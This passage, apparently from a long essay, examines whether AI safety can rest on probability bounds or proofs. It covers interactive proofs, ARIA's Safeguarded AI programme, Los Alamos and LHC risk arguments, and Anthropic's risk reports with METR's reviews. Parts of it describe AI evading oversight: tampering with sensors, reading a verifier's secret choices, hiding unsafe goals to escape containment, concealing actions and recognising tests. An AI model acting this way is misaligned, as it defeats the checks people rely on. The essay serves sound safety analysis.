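So the theorem's guarantee applied only at settings where the player could do very little, even though the game had only 1,024 theories and one of them was exactly right. In a realistic case, neural networks would have to estimate the posterior weights and search for the pessimistic theory, and Bengio and colleagues have no bound on the errors this would introduce. They also ask how to make sure the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

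The data may also record harm wrongly. One theory might predict the actual chlorine level and another the sensor's reading. While the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the AI tampers with the sensor, the data will favour the theory that predicts the reading. A small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

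### A one in 2^100 chance of being fooled

Some proposals use proof to deal with an AI that might lie to its examiners. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover until the chance of accepting a false claim falls below a chosen limit.

Suppose an AI says two maps of the pipe network show different layouts, meaning that no relabelling of the junctions would turn one into the other. With 100 junctions there are about 10^158 relabellings, too many to check. So an engineer secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which map it came from. If the layouts differ, a powerful enough AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled map could equally have come from either, so the AI can only guess. A lying AI therefore has a one in two chance of passing each test, and its chance of passing 100 of them is 2^(−100),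 or less than one in 10^30.

In 2021, Kristen Carlson proposed using interactive proofs to establish the safety of advanced AI, since such proofs work even when the prover is far more capable than the verifier. Carlson wanted to encode the axioms and rules of an AI's behaviour-control system as prime numbers, so that a verifier could use number theory to test claims about them. Carlson gives 2^(−100) as an example of how small the chance of deception can be.

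That figure limits the chance that a false mathematical statement passes the test, which is only one way for harm to happen. If the AI passes,

P(harm) ≤ P(a false statement passes) + P(harm although the statement is true).

Suppose the statement is "the controller obeys these 50 rules", and the rules don't mention lead. If the controller chooses a water source that dissolves lead from old pipes and poisons people in one year out of 1,000, the yearly risk of harm is at least one in 1,000. Reducing the first term from 2^(−10) to 2^(−100) doesn't change that. Encoding the statement into primes doesn't help either, because the statement still covers only the rules that someone encoded.

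The figure also assumes that the engineer's choices stay secret. An AI that can read the engineer's computer can see which map the engineer picked and pass every round. Interactive proofs are useful for questioning an untrusted AI about mathematics, but they don't help show that the specification and the world model are correct.

### Is the physical world provable?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI. An AI can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, however intelligent it is. People can also use an AI's proofs without trusting it, because they can check the proofs with a simple program, which takes only 300 lines for the proof language MetaMath. Tegmark and Omohundro think that if no proof of a system's safety exists, a hostile AI will very likely find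 the system's weakness.

They would have AI write proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would run only this kind of code. Neural networks could discover the algorithms, but the deployed programs would mostly be ordinary code, because a language model's inner workings seem too messy to verify.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The plan would have to pass three checks: the design software would produce only things provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety.

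Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to deduce what a molecule will do in a human body. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the body's initial state accurately enough to apply them. Dickson argues that a model of a physical system can yield a useful estimate of what will happen, but that calling the estimate a guarantee misrepresents it.

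The virus example shows where this objection applies. A synthesiser can provably refuse every DNA sequence on a list, because both the list and the request are strings of letters, but "provably safe for humans" is a claim about human bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People have to learn those facts from experiments, whose results have a margin of error.

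Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a plan that provably works in the model will work in reality with probability at least (1 − w)^n over n steps. This is correct, but the bound then depends on w, and nobody can prove a value for w. If w is one in a million per day, the probability that the model is wrong at some point in a year could be as high as about one in 2,700. That is about 3,700 times the council's limit, before counting any risk inside the model. The question of how far to trust a bound whose premises may be false arises for every kind of safety argument.

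They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans to overpower humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong, including events that neither people nor the AI intend. An attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way.

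Proponents can still reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build models, and it lets a regulator challenge specific assumptions. Making the beliefs explicit doesn't turn an estimate into a guarantee, but proponents can accept this if they describe the result as a theorem with stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the model's predictions while the AI runs, and switching to a simple backup controller when they fail. A guarantee is also easier to obtain if it only has to cover a short period, after which the AI stops unless the verifier approves it again.

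Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is strongest for computers, because engineers can make a chip behave almost exactly like its formal description, which nobody can do for a town. Their forecast that AI would soon make proofs much less work to produce has also held up well, as the machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries show. But the specification still has to be right. They mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A lock proven to open only for the valid code would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros.

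### Safeguarded AI, the British programme

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund research. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple once gave the plan behind it about a 30% chance of working in time.

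The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let other AI systems run things like power grids or clinical trials only with a quantitative guarantee. A successful demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and funded other teams to work on the mathematics and applications. Nine teams were starting on the applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

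By November 2025, Dalrymple had cancelled the machine-learning part. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose AI would therefore soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. Before the decision, he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough to fund.

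ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the applications were meant to show that people could offer dangerous AI through a safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might not make such AI openly available, and ARIA changed direction because it concluded that the assumption was false.

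Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser. Her *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The new plan keeps the idea of a probability bound. A specification might, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. For the waterworks, this would be a marginal safety claim that uses an idle controller as the comparator, which is a poor choice if an idle controller leaves the water untreated.

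The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory, including one on certificates like the danger scores above. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs. At least seven have closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and others are still running.

Of the applied results ARIA describes, the most concrete comes from a team working on drug supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified and validated the most promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test the AI systems. The interviews and models are a sensible beginning, but a bound on the chance that a hospital runs out of a drug would also need a controller, a specification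 and a completed proof.

Eight newer projects, sharing £22 million, are testing whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Much of Dickson's objection doesn't apply to such proofs. They also leave out much of the original goal, since a proof that a waterworks' computer is secure against intruders doesn't limit the chance that its own controller adds too much of a chemical to the water. Ammann's plan still lists water treatment, energy and medical devices as possible later applications, and leaves open whether to announce another round of funding for applications in 2027.

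In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its research areas and made Mathematics for Safe AI part of a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Dalrymple had set out the older area in 2023, and it contained the Safeguarded AI programme. In a note added to Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), ARIA says that the older area's whole remit continues in the new one and that no active funding was affected. Safeguarded AI had changed direction earlier, with the decisions to cancel its machine-learning work and the second round on physical systems.

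## How far can a bound be trusted if its own argument may be wrong?

In the three-state model of the waterworks, the yearly risk of an overdose with the limiter in place is about one in 25 million. This is the risk if the model is right, but the council needs a figure that also allows for the chance that the engineers have made a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument for its low probability is sound. Then

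P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 10^(−9) to the total probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) = 10^(−6). The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

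Lowering the reported figure hardly changes the total. If the report gave one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the total would fall by only 0.1%. If it contained a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) would be zero, and the total would still be one in a million. Here, a proof of safety would lower the total risk barely more than a very low bound would.

Suppose the waterworks engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model leaves out something important, and that the yearly risk of an overdose would then be one in 1,000. The total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 100 times the council's limit, even though the model's own figure was within that limit. The 1% and the one in 1,000 are both credences. Ord and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate such numbers accurately, but rough values are enough to show which term matters.

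When a reported risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an unknown flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general background, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for instance by settling which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculations then produce the number. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct, then

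P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for the flow in a water main but not for the electrons in an atom.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He worked out from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a failed model. Its designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

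Calculation errors are the easiest to count. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Ord and colleagues assumed risk analysts are more careful, and suggested one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable rate.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse in a chain reaction that would spread around the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen, though Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on it hours before the test.

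Konopinski and his colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if burning air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Where the facts were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, in their calculations the hot air always lost more energy as radiation than it gained. The ratio of losses to gains fell below 3 at temperatures of around 100 billion degrees, but a fission bomb would have to burn more than 1,000 tonnes of material to heat enough air to that point.

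The exaggerated assumptions protected the argument against a wrong value for a known reaction, but not against a reaction that nobody had considered. The mathematician Richard Hamming noticed a similar gap when a physicist at Los Alamos asked him to check the arithmetic. Branwen's survey *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reproduces Hamming's story. He told the physicist that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that no experiment could have tested the formulas for nuclear reactions at such energies. The physicist replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. The 1946 report ended by recommending further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

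Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the report gives no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly would accept a risk of at most three in a million. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced that figure.

The Castle Bravo test gives a rough idea of how much the missing estimate matters. Designers at the same laboratory overlooked a reaction and underestimated the energy it released by a factor of two to four. An error that large in the 1946 report could have eliminated the safety margin only near the extreme temperatures, which no planned bomb could produce in enough air. The physical margin is therefore better evidence of safety than Compton's number.

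### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008. Some critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the case for the collider's safety changed.

| Year | Argument for safety | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
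| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future will have enough energy to make a black hole. | In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. |
| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. | Nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. |
| 2008 | Three arguments, each of which applies if the ones before it fail. | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a disaster was still possible, and received replies to some of his points. |

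In their 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that several theories predict the black holes would evaporate rapidly. Stable black holes would be a new danger only if they quickly lost their electric charge, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and any charged black holes made that way would already have come to rest inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano thought a black hole was unlikely to lose its charge without evaporating. If one did, it would either grow too slowly to matter or also destroy dense stars such as white dwarfs, and astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived far longer than that would allow.

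In a talk, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^(−40) that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. This figure is not the probability of a disaster, and it depends on the astrophysics being right. Johnson compared it with error rates in other sciences, where between one in 100 and one in ten papers may contain a serious mistake, and concluded that the upper limit on the risk is mostly the chance that the analysis is wrong.

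That limit is valid but very loose, because it assumes disaster is certain if the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues included the chance of disaster given a flawed analysis. Suppose the LHC is acceptable only if it causes at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10^(−7). If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument.

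There is some reason to choose a low value. A disaster would need extra dimensions of a suitable size, and black holes that form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly. If four such conditions were independent and each had a one in ten chance, the probability of all four would be 0.01%. But those chances are also guesses, so this argument could be wrong too.

The safety report for an earlier collider near New York relied partly on a bound of two in a billion per year, which physicists had derived in about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the derivation had a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk it was meant to exclude. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting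 for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

Johnson also complains that the physicists involved had a stake in the answer. All five members of the LHC's safety group worked in the theory division of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. One of them, John Ellis, called the result a "foregone conclusion", because every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument. The claims also grew stronger from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and another CERN committee called this "proof".

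### How often do arguments fail?

Kornai estimated that at least one paper in a million in mathematics and physics contains an error of reasoning. He divided three known errors by the number of papers published in these fields, which he assumed was at most three million. One error was in an 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it went unnoticed for 11 years. Another was in two of the 47 integrals behind one term in the calculation of the electron's g-factor, a quantity he also used to show how precise physics can be.

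This estimate is a minimum based only on the examples Kornai chose to list. In biomedical research, journals retract about six papers in 100,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. Branwen's survey repeats a much higher figure from Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics. Boas thought perhaps half of the proofs were wrong, although most of the results were true.

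The two halves of Boas's remark correspond to the two factors in the second term of the formula. P(not A) may be as high as one half in published mathematics, but the chance that a theorem is false when its proof is flawed seems much lower. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers, some of which had serious errors. All but one could be repaired without major changes to the theorems. Branwen's survey is a collection of anecdotes, so it supports this pattern but doesn't give a rate.

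Mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, which may be why their theorems tend to be true even when the proofs are flawed. A flawed proof is more dangerous in security, because attackers look for exactly the cases in which the theorem is false. MIRI's article on provable security gives the example of a new kind of digital signature that a team of cryptographers published in 2007 with a four-page proof that it was secure. Two years later another team showed how to break the scheme easily, and the proof turned out to contain an error that nobody had noticed. A capable AI with the wrong goals might likewise look for the cases in which a safety argument fails, and then P(X | not A) could be close to 1.

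### What machine checking changes

Kornai used the classification of finite simple groups as an example of a theorem few people would bet their lives on. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Kornai did not expect a machine-checked proof soon, but the theorem now has one, announced in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

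The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record needed more attention. If all of these were errors in separate articles, the rate would be up to one in 15 articles, many thousands of times Kornai's minimum. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

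Machine checking has thus removed most of the reason to refuse Kornai's bet on this theorem, but some doubt remains about whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the statement rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions written by AI, and reports that the post's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups. The post illustrates how a formal statement can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural way to write it in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

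The proof checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in the checker Lean. Lean's developers fixed the flaw quickly, and Trail of Bits recommended building alternative checkers.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not follow the written one. For a safety bound, such a mismatch matters less than an error in the formal statement. If the formal statement is right and the checker is sound, the bound holds in the model even if the written explanation is wrong.

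The same difficulty arises when AI checks people's work. In December 2026 Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* published Lean versions of research papers, warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. According to 新智元's Chinese-language report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the collection covers about 28,000 papers, and 1,109 of them (about 4%) carry a note that the AI refuted a key result. Some of these refutations may apply only to the AI's mistranslation of the paper. In one case the AI found that a paper had assumed a quantity reaches its minimum, when it might only approach that value. The AI added the missing condition and repaired the proof.

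In Ord and colleagues' terms, machine checking raises P(C) almost to 1 and leaves the other two factors mostly unchanged. Suppose a safety argument has a 0.1% chance of an inadequate theory, a 1% chance of an inadequate model and a 2% chance of a calculation error. Its total chance of a flaw is about 3.1%. Perfect checking reduces this to about 1.1%, less than a threefold improvement. Formalisation can help a little with the model, since it forces engineers to state conditions they had taken for granted. But the waterworks calculation would still pass Lean's check if the real sensors drifted ten times as often as the model assumes.

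### Independent arguments and wider margins

A second argument reduces the risk if it can still be right when the first is wrong. The 2008 analysis of the LHC is strong because it includes such an argument. But a mistake common to all the arguments, such as a misunderstanding of gravity, limits how much the extra ones can help, just as a shared fault limits the benefit of the reactor's second channel.

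Repeated reviews may be much less independent than they look. Before the LHC opened, one of its magnets burst during a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had also missed this. If each review had independently had a 90% chance of catching the error, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in 10,000, so it is far more likely that the reviewers shared an assumption.

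Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, that others try to reach the answer from different theories, and that a "red team" argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. They think these methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude rarer. Johnson's account suggests that a red team would be hard to find, because about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and most of the others know those who do.

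Safety margins help only if they apply to the right quantity. Reducing the reported probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion adds a margin of 1,000 but, as shown above, barely changes the total chance of failure. Ord and colleagues warn that conservative inputs do not protect against a wrong theory or model. A physical margin can protect against such errors, because it makes disaster less likely even when the argument is flawed. For example, a chlorine tank too small to poison anybody protects the town even if the sensors fail in ways nobody thought of, but not if someone keeps refilling the tank.

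### Does this reasoning forbid all confidence?

Any argument might be wrong, including the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that this gives us no reason to avoid dropping the pencil. Since there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause a catastrophe, they say, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out.

A probability estimate can stay very low even when the argument for it may be flawed. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the draw is rigged. Unless there is reason to think it is rigged in favour of this ticket, the ticket's chance is still about one in ten million. P(X | not A) is as small as P(X | A), so the second term adds almost nothing. Doubt about the argument raises the estimate only when a flaw in the argument would make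 the event much more likely.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. In the example where the reported risk is one in a billion and their argument raises it to one in a million, the average is 0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6), or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

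*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, Pascal's mugging, in which someone could block almost any action by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer while nobody has a strong safety argument, but it doesn't settle what to do once a developer presents one that puts the yearly chance of extinction at one in a billion.

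If that argument is flawed, the risk goes back to what it seemed to be without the argument. Suppose this is 10% for the year, the lowest figure AI executives gave for catastrophe, though they named no period. To keep the total risk below Russell's limit of one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than one in ten million. Even Kornai's minimum error rate for published papers is ten times that.

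## Can a safety case for a frontier AI system rest on such a bound today?

A safety case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, cannot yet rest on such a bound. It is possible to calculate a yearly chance that the system causes a catastrophe, but the inputs that matter most are credences, and the calculation multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that may all fail for the same reason. Anthropic has published several safety arguments about its own models and rates the models' risk in words such as "very low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has generally agreed with these ratings but criticised the arguments for them.

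### Six conditions for a catastrophe

A probabilistic safety case would start from a claim such as "the chance that this model causes a catastrophe in a year of use is at most ε". Engineers often support such a claim with a fault tree. They put the catastrophe at the top, list the events that could cause it, and repeat this for each event until they reach ones whose probabilities they can estimate. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and the sum of their probabilities is an upper bound on the chance that at least one happens.

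Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which an AI improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build an AI that is able to start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
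4. People try to give the AI safe goals and fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the parameters were too uncertain. They assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. A safety case built on their tree would therefore not count a peaceful takeover by a well-meaning AI as a failure.

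A chain of AND gates can make a vague opinion look like a precise and reassuring result. If six conditions are treated as independent, giving each a 50% chance yields 1/64, or 1.6%, while giving each a 90% chance yields 53%, which is 34 times higher. Hardly anyone has evidence to settle whether 50% or 90% is closer to the truth for conditions like these.

A developer about to build such an AI can't assume that the first two conditions are false. Relying on the AI to improve its own goals or to be deterred would also be rash, so a cautious developer would set the probabilities of conditions 1, 2, 5 and 6 to 1. If the attempt to give the AI safe goals has a one in 100 chance of failing and containment has a one in 1,000 chance, the product is one in 100,000.

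### How a common cause undoes the product

That multiplication is wrong unless the two failures are independent. Let G be the event that the AI has unsafe goals, and F the event that containment fails. The correct formula is

P(G and F) = P(G) × P(F | G).

The developer used the chance that containment fails for an AI in general, but the formula requires the chance that it fails for an AI with unsafe goals. That chance may be much higher, because an AI that can hide its goals from examiners may also be able to get past its containment.

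Suppose one in ten of the AIs that end up with unsafe goals can do both, and the rest escape containment only one time in 1,000. Then P(F | G) is about 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is 100 times the developer's figure. If AIs with safe goals also escape containment one time in 1,000, containment's overall failure rate is only about one in 500, twice what the developer assumed. Testers who measured containment on a range of AIs could easily overlook this doubling, and so miss the hundredfold increase in the risk of catastrophe.

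Extra safeguards don't help if they share the weakness. If the developer added a third one that fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the failure rates would give a risk of one in 100 million. But if the deceptive AIs can get past that safeguard too, the actual risk stays at about one in 1,000.

The tree also covers only one route to disaster. A full case would need an OR gate above it, with separate branches for other routes, such as an AI helping terrorists make a weapon or quietly sabotaging safety research. The developer would have to bound every branch, and the total would leave out the risk from any branch nobody had thought of.

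### Ratings in words

The fictional RobotCorp case starts with a number that nobody derived, while Anthropic's cases concern real models and use words instead. In the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models then in use might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reported that the work took six months and involved hundreds of people. Bowman also reported that without monitoring the models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the team could not simply argue that they were too weak to be dangerous.

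Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and updated it in April for Claude Mythos Preview, after earlier versions of that model had occasionally concealed what they were doing. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

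| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Readers can see that the risk went up, but not by how much. "Low" may be twice as high as "very low" or 100 times as high. In everyday speech, people might call a 3% chance very low, but 3% a year is 300,000 times the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave as an example.

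Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a fault tree. It separates known misalignment from two unknown forms, one that pervades a model's behaviour and one that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the argument depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would stop it. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

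To multiply these phrases, we have to guess what numbers they mean. Suppose "very unlikely" means the misalignment has a 1% to 5% chance of occurring, "somewhat likely" means the safeguards work 55% to 70% of the time, and such misalignment always leads to catastrophe if nothing stops it. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then between 0.3% and 2.3%. Anthropic did not propose these figures and may have meant much lower ones. But with safeguards this unreliable, the chance of catastrophe would be one in ten million only if the chance of misalignment were one in several million, which is far lower than "very unlikely" usually suggests.

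Anthropic's argument also has an obvious possible common cause of failure. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. This supports the claim that severe misalignment is very unlikely, since Anthropic would probably have seen signs of it, and the claim that monitoring would catch harmful actions in time. If the models do have such capabilities, both claims lose that support. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations, which also include the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. The August document includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which might catch ordinary mistakes but could not protect against a Claude that was hiding something.

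### What METR thought of the arguments

In March 2026 METR reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much the company's alignment tests could detect. The model might have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

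METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It also puts only a loose limit on how often catastrophes happen. By the rule of three, ten weeks without one show only that they happen fewer than about 16 times a year. METR's reviewers could infer more, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe would probably have attracted attention in smaller ways first. That inference depends on a judgment about how dangerous models behave, and it is weaker for a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

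In May, METR was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that an AI might automate research in some field. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Given only the original evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

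This distinction between a conclusion and the argument for it matters in a probability calculation. If reviewers believe the risk is very low for reasons outside the safety case, their belief rests on those reasons, and somebody would have to quantify them too.

Two further reviews dealt with the August document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the result in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as challenging Anthropic's method but still affirming that the risk was low.

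METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much greater access. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, even for people who had seen it. Outsiders could not check a probability based on such evidence themselves and would have to trust METR's account of it.

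### Who asks for a number?

In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for them to feel good about their plans, and his own estimate was about 90%. He called this chance the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton. Kent could not trace Compton's limit for the first atomic test to any meaningful calculation.

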